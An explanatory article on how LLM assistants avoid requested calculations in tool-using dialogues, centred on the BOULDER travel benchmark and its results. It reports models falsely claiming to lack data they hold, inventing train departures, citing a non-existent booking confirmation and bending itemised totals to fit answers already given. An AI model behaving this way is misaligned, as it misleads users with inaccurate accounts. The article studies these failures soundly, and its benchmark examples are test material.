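# How language-model assistants avoid requested computations in multi-turn tool use

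## What it means for an assistant to avoid a task

A language-model assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that replies to messages written in ordinary language. People ask it practical questions with definite answers, such as how much tickets for a group of four will cost or how far the hotel is from the restaurant. Sometimes the assistant avoids the task, which means it replies without working out the answer even though it has the figures and can do the calculation.

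*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) contains a clear example. The researchers gave Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model from Cohere, a train timetable and asked how often trains run on average between 20:00 and midnight. The model listed the twelve departures in that window, divided 240 minutes by 12 and answered that a train runs every 20 minutes. The correct figure is 19 minutes. The researchers also asked the same question at the end of a conversation in which the model played a travel assistant. Although the timetable was in that conversation, the model apologized, said it had no access to the required information and offered other help.

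Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers ran the same copy of the model both times and set it to always choose the most likely next piece of text instead of picking at random. They changed the material around the question.

### What the model receives

A language model continues text. To make an assistant out of it, developers train it further on conversations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. The model writes the messages of one participant only, the assistant. (OpenAI's revision of October 2026 calls the model GPT instead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. "Assistant" remains the handier word for models in general.)

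A turn is one message from the user or the assistant, and a multi-turn exchange has several of each. A system prompt usually comes before the first turn. It contains standing instructions from whoever built the application, and the user normally does not see it. OpenAI distinguishes its own "system" messages from the application builder's "developer" messages, but most people use "system prompt" for both. In the train example, the system prompt gave the model the role of a helpful travel guide for Cambridge, described its four areas of work (restaurants, hotels, attractions and trains), gave the date and time, and included an instruction to be friendly and polite. It did not limit the length of replies or forbid arithmetic.

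Many assistants also have tools, meaning outside programs such as a train search or a booking system. The model cannot run these itself. It can only write a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, sets out the cycle:

1. The application sends the model the user's message along with descriptions of the available tools.
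2. The model responds with a tool call.
3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application sends the model a new request that contains the original messages, the call and the result.
5. The cycle repeats until the model responds with something other than a call, normally its answer to the user.

Because of the resending in step 4, the tool result is part of the text the model has just received when it writes its final answer, so the model does not need to retain the timetable from earlier.

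Helping a user find or book something through a conversation like this is called task-oriented dialogue. Engineers traditionally built such systems from separate modules that ran in sequence, such as one to interpret the request and another to word the reply. Recent systems often use a single language model for the whole task, both calling the tools and talking to the user. By default, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model chooses on each turn whether to call a tool or respond directly. The Cambridge system prompt similarly instructed the model to either respond with a message or call a tool.

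Kartáč and colleagues print the full sequence of messages for a question about trains from Broxbourne to Cambridge, with the same wording as the question above. An outline follows.

| Message | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | The travel-guide role, instructions, date and time, descriptions of the tools |
| Greeting | Assistant | An offer of help |
| First request | User | Trains from Broxbourne to Cambridge on Thursday |
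| Tool call | Assistant | A train search with the two stations and the day filled in |
| Tool result | Search program | The trains that match, with times, durations and prices |
| Follow-up | Assistant | 59 trains found; does the user have a preferred departure time? |
| Question | User | How often trains run on average between 20:00 and midnight |
| Reply | Assistant | The message under test |

The model under test wrote only the last row. The researchers scripted everything above it, including the assistant's earlier messages and the tool call, for a benchmark that poses each problem both alone and in a dialogue. The model did not have to find the right search or get its inputs right, because the script already included the correct search and its result.

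The system had seven tools for searching, reserving and buying. None of them computed an average interval or returned any part of the answer. The model therefore had to pick out the evening departures, count them and divide in its own reply, as it had done when given the question alone.

A real traveller would have trouble noticing the problem. OpenAI points out that users typically see only the messages that the application chooses to show them, which only sometimes include messages to and from tools. A traveller who hasn't seen the search result has no particular reason to doubt the assistant when it says the information is unavailable.

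### Three conditions

A reply is a case of task avoidance when all of these hold:

- The request calls for a computation or a lookup.
- The model has the data and has shown that it can do the work.
- The reply does not rest on that work.

Requiring that the request call for a computation or lookup excludes small talk and questions where the user wants only a loose answer. A general answer is fine if someone asks whether a city is pleasant in spring, but not if they ask, "What is the total for the four of us?"

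An assistant is avoiding a task only if it has the data the task requires. If the data is missing, saying so is truthful. Had the train search come back empty, "I don't have that information" would have been the right thing to write. The same applies when a conversation has grown too long for the model to process. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT truncates such conversations, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. For lookups, an assistant counts as having the data if it has a tool that would fetch it. An assistant that has a working train search but gives a departure time without running it therefore can't claim that the data was missing.

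The evidence of ability comes from the same model solving the same problem when it stands alone. Without that evidence, a failure to answer might only mean that the model is weak at arithmetic. Kartáč and colleagues therefore confined their analysis of failures to problems where the answer was correct in isolation and incorrect in the dialogue. (Command A's 20 minutes gets in on a slightly generous reading. They describe it as within a minute of the target.)

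"Can do the work" means only that the model did the work with the same data under easier conditions. The model may still be unable to do it in the dialogue. For example, a model that can average train intervals in a clean prompt might be unable to do so when a role, seven tool descriptions and half a conversation precede the question. Experiments are needed to determine why it did not do the work in the dialogue.

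The hardest thing to establish is whether a reply is based on the requested computation, because the reader sees only the text, not how the model produced it. Command A's apology is easy to judge because it contains no result. A bare number is harder, because models can do some arithmetic without writing out the steps. "Every 19 minutes" might come from a proper count, and a wrong figure might come from an unwritten calculation with an error in it.

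The inference is stronger when a reply contradicts itself. In another example from Kartáč and colleagues, Command A had to total a hotel booking. It first gave the total as £1,024, then listed amounts of £750, £365 and £73, and wrote that these add up to £1,024. The correct sum is £1,188. The researchers call this pattern post-hoc rationalization and treat it as a separate category. It is a borderline case under the three conditions because the reply includes a calculation, and two of its three steps may be correct, but the answer does not seem to have come from that calculation.

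Task avoidance takes two forms. In a substituted answer, the assistant gives a guess, a rule of thumb or a stock phrase instead of the computed result. For example, it answers "every hour" when the timetable shows something else. In a non-answer, the assistant gives no result and instead says it can't do the task, asks the user for information that is already in the conversation, or confirms that all is done without giving the figure. Command A's apology is a non-answer and not a policy refusal, in which a model declines a request on the ground that fulfilling it would be wrong, because no policy forbids averaging train times.

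Kartáč and colleagues use "task avoidance" only for non-answers and put shortcuts under "heuristics and templates". Their narrower usage has some merit, because the two do different harm. A user who gets a non-answer knows that the question is still open, but a plausible wrong distance may lead a user to decide to walk. In both cases, though, the model could have worked out the requested result but replied without doing so. The researchers also name the two together as the primary reasons for the large gap between isolated and dialogue scores on their spatial tasks, which cover distances, directions and routes. The broader term, which covers both, is more useful for asking why the model doesn't do the work.

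### Honest mistakes, and the word "lazy"

Command A's answer in the isolated setting was also wrong, by about a minute, but the model attempted the computation rather than avoiding it. It divided the whole four hours by the number of trains, which gives 20 minutes. The first train leaves at 20:07 and the last at 23:37, so the 12 departures have 11 gaps over 210 minutes, an average of about 19 minutes. This was an ordinary mistake in a calculation based on the timetable, and anyone who reads the working can find and correct it.

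DeepSeek V3.2, a larger model in the same study, made a worse mistake of the same kind. It had to take 60% off a £28.70 ticket, but multiplied the price by 0.6 to get £17.22. A passenger with a 60% discount pays the other 40%, or £11.48. The model used the right price and discount, and attempted the calculation. OpenAI's term "execution errors" suits this class of failure, in which the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out.

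In practice, mistakes and avoidance can be hard to tell apart, as the hotel bill shows, but the distinction matters because they need different fixes. Better arithmetic or a check on the final figure would correct the discount. Neither would have helped the traveller who got an apology, because the assistant did no arithmetic and gave no figure.

"Avoidance" here describes a reply that lacks the requested computation. It does not imply that the model disliked the question, wanted to save effort, or withheld an answer it knew. The same caution applies to "lazy", a common term in this area whose meaning varies. *D-CORE* (2026), a study of training models for complex tool use, applies "lazy reasoning" to long passages of repeated second-guessing, which it attributes to training methods and data.

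Users popularized the word "lazy" for assistants that avoid tasks in late 2023. In *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?*, Matsakis (2023) reported complaints that OpenAI's most advanced models had begun refusing some prompts or telling people how to do the tasks themselves. OpenAI replied from the ChatGPT account, in a post that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, that it had not updated GPT-4 since 11 November and that the change was not intentional. In January 2024 it released an updated GPT-4 Turbo, which it presented in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) as a way to reduce "laziness", meaning the model's failure to complete tasks.

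Later attempts to measure laziness have mostly kept to that sense. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, define it as cutting a response short or complying with only part of a request. In their test, GPT-4o wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay and gave five items when asked for eight. The test used only three prompts, so these results are best read as illustrations. This kind of laziness is also a little different from task avoidance, because the model does part of the work and the reader can see how much is missing. When a model guesses a train interval instead of calculating it, the reader can't tell from the answer that the calculation was skipped.

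## Measuring avoidance by posing the same problem alone and in a dialogue

The train example comes from BOULDER, a benchmark (a set of test problems with known answers) that Kartáč and colleagues built. Each problem has an isolated version and a dialogue version with the same data. The dialogue gap is a model's isolated score minus its dialogue score. A model that solves 90 of 100 problems in isolation and 50 in dialogue has a gap of 0.40.

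The researchers released a first version in March 2026 and published the study in July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The results below are for the eight models in the March version, although the July abstract has nine.

### The problems

BOULDER has eight tasks, all about travel to or around Cambridge.

| Task | What the user asks for | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
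| Ticket price | The total train fare for a group | Exact match, to the nearest pound |
| Hotel price | The total for a group in several rooms | Exact match |
| Departure time | The last train that arrives before sunset | Exact match |
| Departure frequency | The average interval between trains in part of the day | Size of the error in minutes |
| Opening hours | The restaurants that are open during a given period | Share of the named restaurants that are correct |
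| Distance | How far the hotel is from the restaurant | Size of the error in metres |
| Direction | Whether an attraction is, say, north of a restaurant | Exact match |
| Shortest path | The best order for walking to two to four attractions | Exact match |

The problems require only school-level mathematics. A ticket price covers two to six passengers, some with return tickets (twice the single fare), some in first class (one and a half times the standard fare) and some with discounts. For a distance, the model gets each place's position in metres east and north of a corner of the map and can use Pythagoras' theorem. For example, one gallery in the data is 156 metres west and 1,275 metres south of a restaurant called La Margherita, so they are about 1,280 metres apart in a straight line. Direction problems are easier still, because the model only has to compare two numbers.

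Some problems also need common sense. In one, six people book a hotel for two nights. Two take single rooms at £40 a night, and the other four share two double rooms, each £75 a night. One of the four arrives a day late, but this doesn't change the bill because the hotel charges by the room. The singles cost £160 and the doubles £300, so the total is £460.

Alibaba's Qwen3 30B solved this problem correctly when it was posed alone. It listed the rooms, worked out that the late guest did not change the price, and added up the bill. In the dialogue, it first gave a total of £330 and then listed items that came to £305. It wrote that it would recalculate, but instead repeated the £330 total and attributed it to a booking confirmation.

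### How the researchers make a pair

Kartáč and colleagues used only the database of trains, hotels, restaurants and attractions from MultiWOZ, a 2018 collection of travel conversations, and wrote new conversations. The original trains ran at very regular intervals, which would have made the frequency task too easy, so the researchers simulated two operators on the same route and varied the service by time of day. They also gave restaurants random opening hours and adjusted ticket prices at random.

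The changes also help with contamination, a common problem with benchmarks. Models' training text, much of it from the internet, may include an old test and its answers. A program generates BOULDER's problems by drawing new values (a route, a number of guests, a time window) and computing the correct answer from them, so the researchers can produce a fresh set at any time. For the study they generated 100 problems per task, or 800 in all.

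The program makes the isolated version by putting the data and the question into a single user message. It makes the dialogue version by filling in a conversation template, a script with blanks for details such as the station or the type of food. In the distance task, for example, the user asks for a hotel, and the assistant searches, recommends one and books it. The user then asks for a restaurant, and the assistant searches again and suggests one. Finally, the user asks how far apart the two are. To vary the wording, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model and one of the eight under test, to write ten paraphrases of each template. They checked by hand that the meaning had not changed.

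Every model receives the same scripts, which already contain the correct searches, so a wrong answer can't come from a bad search or from a misunderstanding earlier in the conversation.

A third setting adds instructions to the dialogue prompt to be concise and conversational and to write at most two short sentences. Voice assistants often need a limit like this. Low scores would be less surprising in this setting because the limit leaves little room for written working.

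The two versions of a problem differ slightly in wording and also in layout. In the train example that the researchers print in full, the isolated prompt is an instruction to "calculate" how often trains run, while the traveller in the dialogue just asks how often they run. The isolated Limehouse prompt also contains "calculate". An explicit instruction to calculate may encourage a model to show its working, so the verb could account for some of the gap. In the shortest-path dialogue, the user asks about the attractions one at a time, which spreads their positions over several search results.

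### From a reply to a score

A travel assistant answers in ordinary sentences, so it can word the same answer in different ways, such as "every 20 minutes" or "three trains an hour". Many benchmarks avoid this variation by telling the model to put its final answer in a fixed format. Kartáč and colleagues didn't want to do that, because people don't talk to real assistants that way. They used a second language model, a version of Qwen3 30B, as a parser. It reads a reply and extracts the total price, the departure time or whatever else the task calls for, and it returns an empty value if the reply doesn't contain that information.

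The parser only extracts the price, and a program then compares it with the known answer. Because extracting a price is much easier than judging a calculation, this method is more reliable than the common practice of asking one language model to grade another.

Parsers still make mistakes, so the researchers checked 30 replies by hand for every combination of task, model and setting, or 5,760 replies in all (30% of the total). The parser was right about 95% of the time on opening hours, its worst task, and almost 99% of the time on hotel prices, its best. Among the models, its accuracy was lowest on replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 93%. Two people independently annotated 160 of the values and agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

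The researchers then used the checks to correct the scores. The method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, who developed it for studies that add a large number of machine predictions to a smaller set of experimental data. It produces valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the system that makes the predictions. For an average score, the correction is:

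θ* = (1/N) Σ Ŷᵢ − (1/M) Σ (Ŷᵢ − Yᵢ)

N is the number of replies, and M is the number a person has checked. Ŷ is a reply's score based on the parser's reading, and Y is its score based on the person's reading. The first term is the plain average, and the second is the parser's average error on the checked replies.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers correct by the parser's readings. On the 30 checked replies, it gets 18 correct by the parser's readings and 17 by the human readings. The parser-based score on those replies is too high by 1/30, or about 0.03, so the corrected overall score is about 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57.

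The confidence interval takes both sources of uncertainty into account:

θ* ± z √(σ²(Ŷ − Y)/M + σ²(Ŷ)/N)

Here σ² is the variance, which measures how much the values differ from one another, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the example, the interval extends about 0.12 on either side of the corrected score. A difference of 0.05 between two scores on a single task therefore means little, but many of the differences between isolated and dialogue scores are several times larger than 0.12.

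Distances and train intervals need another step, because an answer can be slightly wrong or wildly wrong. The researchers convert the error E to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + E/k)

The constant k is the error that earns half marks. It is 500 metres for distances and 5 minutes for train intervals, which the paper describes as marginally acceptable errors. A reply with no answer counts as an infinite error and scores 0.

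If a hotel and a restaurant are about 600 metres apart, a reply of 700 metres is off by 100 and scores 1 / (1 + 100/500), or about 0.83. A reply of "1.5 miles" is about 2,414 metres, so it is off by 1,814 and scores about 0.22. An apology with no figure scores 0.

So a bad guess scores higher than an admission that the question is still open, even though the guess could do a traveller more harm. The scoring is valid as a measure of closeness to the right answer, but a higher distance score in dialogue may mean only that a model guessed more often, not that it did more of the work.

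### Results by model

The averages in this table are plain means of the eight task scores that Kartáč and colleagues report for each model, not figures quoted from their paper. The gaps come from the unrounded averages. A number with a "B" in a model's name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Model | Isolated | Dialogue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
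| Qwen3 4B | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Command A 111B | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 671B | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

All eight models do worse in dialogue than when given the same problem alone. Their average score falls from 0.90 to 0.54, and the drop is statistically significant even for the strongest models. The dialogue score is lower in 62 of the 64 combinations of model and task, and both exceptions involve Gemini.

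The isolated scores would have been a poor guide to which assistant to use. Qwen3 4B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are only 0.06 apart in isolation but 0.41 apart in dialogue, so a developer who saw only the isolated scores might reasonably choose the small Qwen model to save money.

Larger models tend to score higher in dialogue, but not always. The three Qwen3 models improve with size, from 0.37 to 0.54 to 0.71. But Command A scores much lower than Qwen3 30B despite being almost four times its size, and DeepSeek V3.2 scores lower than Qwen3 235B despite being the largest of the models whose size is public.

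Scores in the ordinary dialogue setting were often only slightly higher than under the two-sentence limit. The models wrote much shorter replies in both dialogue settings than in isolation, although only one of those settings had a length limit.

The eight task scores in Gemini's row give an isolated average of 0.80, but the text of the study gives a figure only slightly above 0.70. The researchers describe their overall scores as averages of the task scores, so the two numbers should match, and the study doesn't explain why they don't. With the lower figure, Gemini's gap would be about 0.12 instead of 0.22.

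Both figures understate what Gemini can do. In isolation, it often wrote Python code instead of solving the problem itself. This lowered its score most on ticket prices, to 0.33. It can calculate fares, since it scored 0.97 on the same task when the researchers merged the user's requests in the dialogue into a single message and removed the tools. Its gap on ticket prices is only 0.01 because it did badly both in isolation (0.33) and in the dialogue (0.32), so a small gap is reassuring only when the isolated score is high.

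### Results by task

The gap also varies widely between tasks. These are averages over the eight models, calculated in the same way.

| Task | Isolated | Dialogue | Gap | Lowest and highest model in dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| Shortest path | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.16 to 0.67 |
| Hotel price | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.15 to 0.84 |
| Direction | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.35 to 0.99 |
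| Ticket price | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.95 |
| Departure time | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.98 |
| Departure frequency | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.28 to 0.84 |
| Opening hours | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.65 to 0.98 |

Distance is the most striking case. Given the problem alone, seven of the models scored 1.00 and Gemini scored 0.98, so all of them could apply the formula almost without error. In dialogue, none scored above 0.40. A reply that is off by 750 metres scores 0.40, and that is a long way in a city the size of Cambridge.

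Command A's distance score fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Even a guess that was 10 kilometres out would score about 0.05, so for the average to round to 0.00, roughly nine in ten replies or more must have contained no distance. DeepSeek V3.2 (0.04) and Qwen3 4B (0.03) probably gave none in a large share of their replies too. Mistral Small scored 0.36, and its replies in the study include rounded distances that it did not derive from the data. Non-answers and substituted answers look like two forms of the same failure, but substituted answers score much higher.

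There are two possible orders for visiting two attractions, six for three and 24 for four. If the three cases are equally common, a model that picked an order at random would find the shortest path about 24% of the time. Five of the eight models scored between 0.24 and 0.30 in dialogue. This suggests that their methods worked little better than random guessing, though they may not have been guessing, because a consistent but bad rule could produce the same score.

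Similarly, the answer to a direction question should be "yes" about half the time, and Mistral Small scored 0.48, about what it would get by always saying yes. Qwen3 4B scored 0.35, worse than random guessing, which can happen because a reply that doesn't commit to yes or no counts as wrong.

Opening hours has the smallest gap, possibly in part because of the scoring. The researchers use precision, the share of the restaurants a model names that are correct, and precision doesn't penalize omissions. If four restaurants are open all afternoon, an assistant that names only one of them gets full marks, so a model that checked only the first restaurant on the list would do well.

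### How much of the gap is avoidance?

The gap measures how much worse a model does in dialogue, whatever the cause. On tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, it equals the share of problems the model solves only in isolation minus the share it solves only in dialogue. Qwen3 4B's ticket-price score fell from 0.83 to 0.20, so it must have solved at least about 63 of the 100 problems in isolation but failed them in dialogue, though we can't tell from the score how it failed them.

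Kartáč and colleagues read through failures of this kind and described eight common types, only some of which are task avoidance in the broad sense.

| Failure type | Example in dialogue | Task avoidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Task avoidance (in their narrower sense) | An apology instead of a train interval | Yes, a non-answer |
| Heuristics and templates | A round number of miles unrelated to the map data | Yes, a substituted answer |
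| Post-hoc rationalization | The £330 hotel bill with items that come to £305 | Borderline |
| Hallucinated data | A claim that a restaurant is closed on Thursdays, when the search result gives its Thursday hours | Only if the invention replaces the work |
| Self-contradictory answers | A 21:39 departure as the last train to arrive before sunset at 21:18 | Hard to tell |
| Rule inversion | Charging 60% of the fare for a 60% discount | No |
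| Boundary failures | Treating an arrival at 13:54 as later than sunset at 16:07 | No |
| Constraint drift | Changing "open for at least an hour" to "open for at least a moment" | No |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the boundary failure in the table. Given the problem alone, it checked the arrivals one by one and correctly chose the 14:09 departure, which reaches Cambridge at 15:54. In the dialogue, it recommended the 11:09, three hours earlier than necessary, and wrote that this was the only train to arrive before sunset. This was a mistake rather than avoidance, because Claude did look at the timetable and compare times.

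Rule inversions can be just as plain. Qwen3 235B had to say whether the gallery near La Margherita was north of the restaurant. The gallery's northing, its distance north of the corner of the map, is 8,790 metres and the restaurant's is 10,065, so the gallery is to the south. The model explained this correctly in isolation. In the dialogue it referred to the gallery's coordinates but said that they put it further north. (The answer printed beside this example is "yes", which is a slip: the coordinates rule it out, and the researchers themselves count the isolated "no" as correct.)

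The researchers say which types are common, and sometimes which models are prone to them, but they did not publish how often each type occurs. We therefore can't tell whether, for example, avoidance accounts for 0.20 of DeepSeek V3.2's gap of 0.35. Two labs could report the same dialogue gap, one for a model that keeps apologizing and another for a model that keeps getting discounts backwards.

The spatial tasks (distance, direction and shortest path) allow a rough lower estimate of how much of the gap comes from avoidance. The researchers name shortcuts and non-answers as the primary reasons for the gap in these three tasks, which make up 55% of the gap across all eight. If "primary" means more than half, avoidance would account for at least about a quarter of the overall gap, even if it contributed nothing in the other five tasks. The true share is probably higher, since apologies and rounded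 train intervals also appear in those tasks. But the estimate depends heavily on how "primary" is interpreted, and counting even a few hundred replies by type would give a much better one.

Distance is the best task for studying avoidance. The isolated scores are almost perfect, so nearly every failure in dialogue is on a problem the model can solve alone. The calculation is a single formula, with no discounts to invert or time limits to misread. The very low scores in dialogue also suggest missing answers, as with Command A. Ticket and hotel prices are harder to interpret because they involve more steps, and a wrong total could come from a mistake in any of them rather than from avoidance.

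### Scripts and real conversations

The scripted conversations make the comparison fair but less realistic. In ordinary use, a model writes its own earlier messages and chooses its own searches. It might search for only the evening trains, which would leave a shorter list to count, or search badly and make the problem impossible to solve. BOULDER's dialogue scores therefore measure how models handle the last step of a conversation that has gone well, and an assistant that runs the whole conversation could do better or worse.

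Each test also ends with the reply to the user's question, so the researchers didn't test whether a reminder would help. A traveller who got an apology might well write back, "But you just showed me the timetable", and the model might then do the calculation. If one reminder were enough, non-answers would be more of an annoyance than a serious failure. Users would be less likely to prompt a correction of substituted answers, because a traveller who has been told "1.5 miles" has no obvious reason to ask again.

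The models also did not use a separate reasoning stage, in which a model works through a problem before starting its visible reply. Any written working therefore had to appear in the message to the user, where a long calculation can look out of place. The researchers consider a reasoning stage an obvious remedy, but too slow and expensive for most assistants of this kind.

The researchers also ran compressed copies of four of the models to fit their hardware. Compression can lower a model's scores, but it applies in both settings, so it affects the gap between them less than the scores themselves. The narrow range of problems is a more important limit. All eight tasks are about travel and have short answers that a program can check, and the researchers caution that they may not reflect the reasoning needed for something like medical advice.

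## Guesses, rules of thumb and stock phrases in place of a result

When BOULDER's problems appeared outside a dialogue, the models usually wrote out a long calculation before answering. In dialogue, they often used a shortcut instead, such as a part of town, a round number or a plain "yes". Some of these draw on real information about the places and sometimes lead to the right answer, but others have no visible connection to the data.

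### Parts of town instead of coordinates

Solving a direction problem only requires comparing two coordinates. But Kartáč and colleagues found that models in dialogue often relied instead on street names or the area of town, such as "east" or "centre".

In one reply, Qwen3 4B gave the addresses of the Cambridge Museum of Technology and the Grafton Hotel Restaurant, noted that both are in the east area, and concluded that "they are not south of each other". Two places in the east area can still be north or south of each other. One must be south of the other unless their northings are identical, so the conclusion is almost certainly false.

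The rule works better when the areas differ. A restaurant in the north area is very probably north of an attraction in the south area, so a model that relies on areas will get some directions right. A developer who tries only a few questions may therefore not notice a problem.

The scoring may make this shortcut look slightly worse than it is. The parser is instructed to label a reply "unknown" if it puts both places in the same area, so Qwen3 4B could lose the mark even when "no" happened to be right. That may be one reason it scored below chance on this task.

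Larger models also used areas. When asked whether a park called Sheep's Green was west of a restaurant, Qwen3 235B answered no and added that both were in the south area. It then wrote that the park was slightly to the west of the leisure park where the restaurant is, but "not significantly west". By that description the answer should have been yes, and comparing two numbers would have settled the question.

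The shortest-path task requires more work because the model has to compare whole routes, which takes six distances for three attractions and ten for four. Some models instead grouped the attractions by area, so that the traveller would finish one part of town before moving to the next. This is reasonable advice for a day out, but it doesn't always give the shortest walk.

In an invented example, a museum is 300 metres east of the hotel, a church is 400 metres north of it, and a gallery is 300 metres east and 400 metres north. The museum and church count as central, but the gallery is just over the boundary into the east area. The shortest walk goes to the museum, the gallery and then the church, a total of 300 + 400 + 300 = 1,000 metres. A model that visits the central sights first would send the traveller to the museum, the church and then the gallery, a total of 300 + 500 + 300 = 1,100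 metres.

BOULDER gives no credit for a near miss on the shortest-path task, although few travellers would mind an extra 100 metres. The low scores therefore show that the models didn't find the best route, but the routes they gave may not have been bad.

### Stock distances and "Yes, it is"

For distances, the models often gave round numbers of miles, such as 1.5 or 2.5. The choice of unit suggests that they did not use the coordinates, which are in metres. Mistral Small put the hotel Kirkwood House and the restaurant Royal Spice "approximately 1.5 miles apart" and described this as about a 30-minute walk. The real distance is about 600 metres, which takes seven or eight minutes. The two wrong figures are consistent with each other, and a traveller who believed them might pay for an unnecessary taxi.

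Mistral Small usually answered direction questions with "Yes, it is." It said yes nearly every time, whatever the coordinates, so its dialogue score was close to chance. It could compare the numbers, since it scored 0.99 on these problems in isolation.

A correct "yes" from this model is therefore no evidence that it did the comparison. Asking the reverse question as well can help show whether it did, because a place can't be both north and south of another. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), a study of 15 leading models, applied this kind of check and found models that gave the same answer to both versions of a question. In one example, the model justified "no" with a different argument each time, whereas Mistral Small gave no argument.

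### A train every 90 minutes

In one reply about train intervals, Command A listed departures from Broxbourne to Cambridge at 19:27, 20:57, 22:27 and 23:57, then wrote "That's roughly every two hours." The three gaps between these trains total 270 minutes, so the average is 90 minutes.

Kartáč and colleagues report that Command A tended to answer with "typical" intervals such as one or two hours, even straight after a list of departures that contradicted them. This answer may be another example. It doesn't look like a slip in the division, because dividing 270 minutes by the four trains instead of the three gaps would give 67.5 minutes. The most charitable explanation is that the model worked out an hour and a half and rounded it up to a whole number of hours.

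The answer is off by 30 minutes, so it scores 1 / (1 + 30/5), or about 0.14, under BOULDER's formula. A traveller who had just missed the 20:57 might expect the next train at about 23:00, miss the 22:27, and have to wait for the 23:57. But the reply includes the real times, so a careful reader could correct the error.

### Answering first and justifying afterwards

In isolation, the models typically put the answer at the end, but in dialogue they often put it in the first sentence and explained it afterwards. Answering first was most common in price calculations, and DeepSeek V3.2, Command A, Qwen3 30B and Mistral Small did it often.

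Sometimes the explanation leads to a different answer from the one the model gave. Command A gave the total for a six-night stay as £780, then listed £240 for a single room and £600 for two doubles, which add up to £840. The model didn't mention the difference and asked whether the user wanted to go ahead with the booking.

In other replies, the model forced the arithmetic to fit. Command A, for example, gave a bill of £1,024 whose items add up to £1,188. The items look sound, consistently charging £50 a night for a single room and £73 for a double. Only the last line is wrong, where the model had to make the items match a total it had already given.

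In its £330 bill for the Limehouse hotel, Qwen3 30B also doubled each nightly rate only once, as if the group needed one room of each kind instead of two, and added a third double room for the guest who was arriving late. It cited a booking confirmation for the total, but none existed because the assistant had only recommended the hotel.

Models also invented data to support a first answer. The correct interval in one problem was 60 minutes, but Qwen3 30B began with "every 30 minutes" and listed nine departures from 19:16 to 23:16, exactly half an hour apart. Every second train in the list was made up. (Models may also invent values when a tool fails, but here the search had worked.)

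Qwen3 235B did something similar on another route where trains ran hourly. It answered "every 20 to 30 minutes" and added a false departure at 19:38, between real trains at 19:18 and 20:18. Even with the extra train, the departures in its reply are 48 minutes apart on average.

BOULDER gives Qwen3 30B's invented half-hourly trains the same 0.14 as Command A's "roughly every two hours", since both are off by 30 minutes. The invented trains could do more harm, because a traveller who turns up for one has to wait for the next real train. Command A's summary is poor, but its list of trains is real, so a traveller can still use it to catch one.

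### Why the working has to come first

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It calculates a probability for each possible next token from the text so far:

P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the next token, and x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it, including the system prompt, the conversation and the search results. Later tokens in the reply can't affect xₜ because they don't exist yet.

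When Qwen3 30B wrote "£330", the preceding text contained the room rates and the guests' plans but no subtotals, so the model had to do any calculation internally as it produced those few characters. Models can do some arithmetic this way, but a bill with several rooms, nights and exceptions is much harder. When the model worked through the same bill in isolation, it first wrote down subtotals for the singles and the doubles, so the last step was a simple addition of figures already in the text.

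When a model writes its working after its answer, the working can still show that the answer is wrong, and the model can then correct it. Qwen3 30B wrote that it would recalculate, but it returned to the £330 that was already in the text.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much worse models do when they answer immediately. They compared chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a forced answer, in which they wrote the opening of the final answer themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens.

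One of their examples uses the same version of Qwen3 30B that Kartáč and colleagues tested. The problem is to find the number you multiply 10 by to divide it by two-thirds, and the correct answer is 3/2. The model got this right when it wrote its working first, but gave "10 × 3/2" when forced to answer at once.

The wider test covered 29 openly available models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The researchers also asked for only the final answer without forcing it, but models often wrote a long reply. On the questions where they wrote one, forced answers were right 17.7% of the time and answers after chain-of-thought were right 46.9% of the time. Stronger models also lose accuracy when forced. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its separate reasoning mode off, scored 16 percentage points lower. The researchers acknowledge that cutting a model off may affect its answers in other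 ways, so the missing work may not explain all of the loss.

How much accuracy an assistant loses by answering directly also depends on the question. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, by Sprague and colleagues, reports that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, direct answers were almost as accurate as chain-of-thought unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. An assistant can therefore probably answer directly when someone asks what kind of food a restaurant serves, but it should work out a total bill before stating it.

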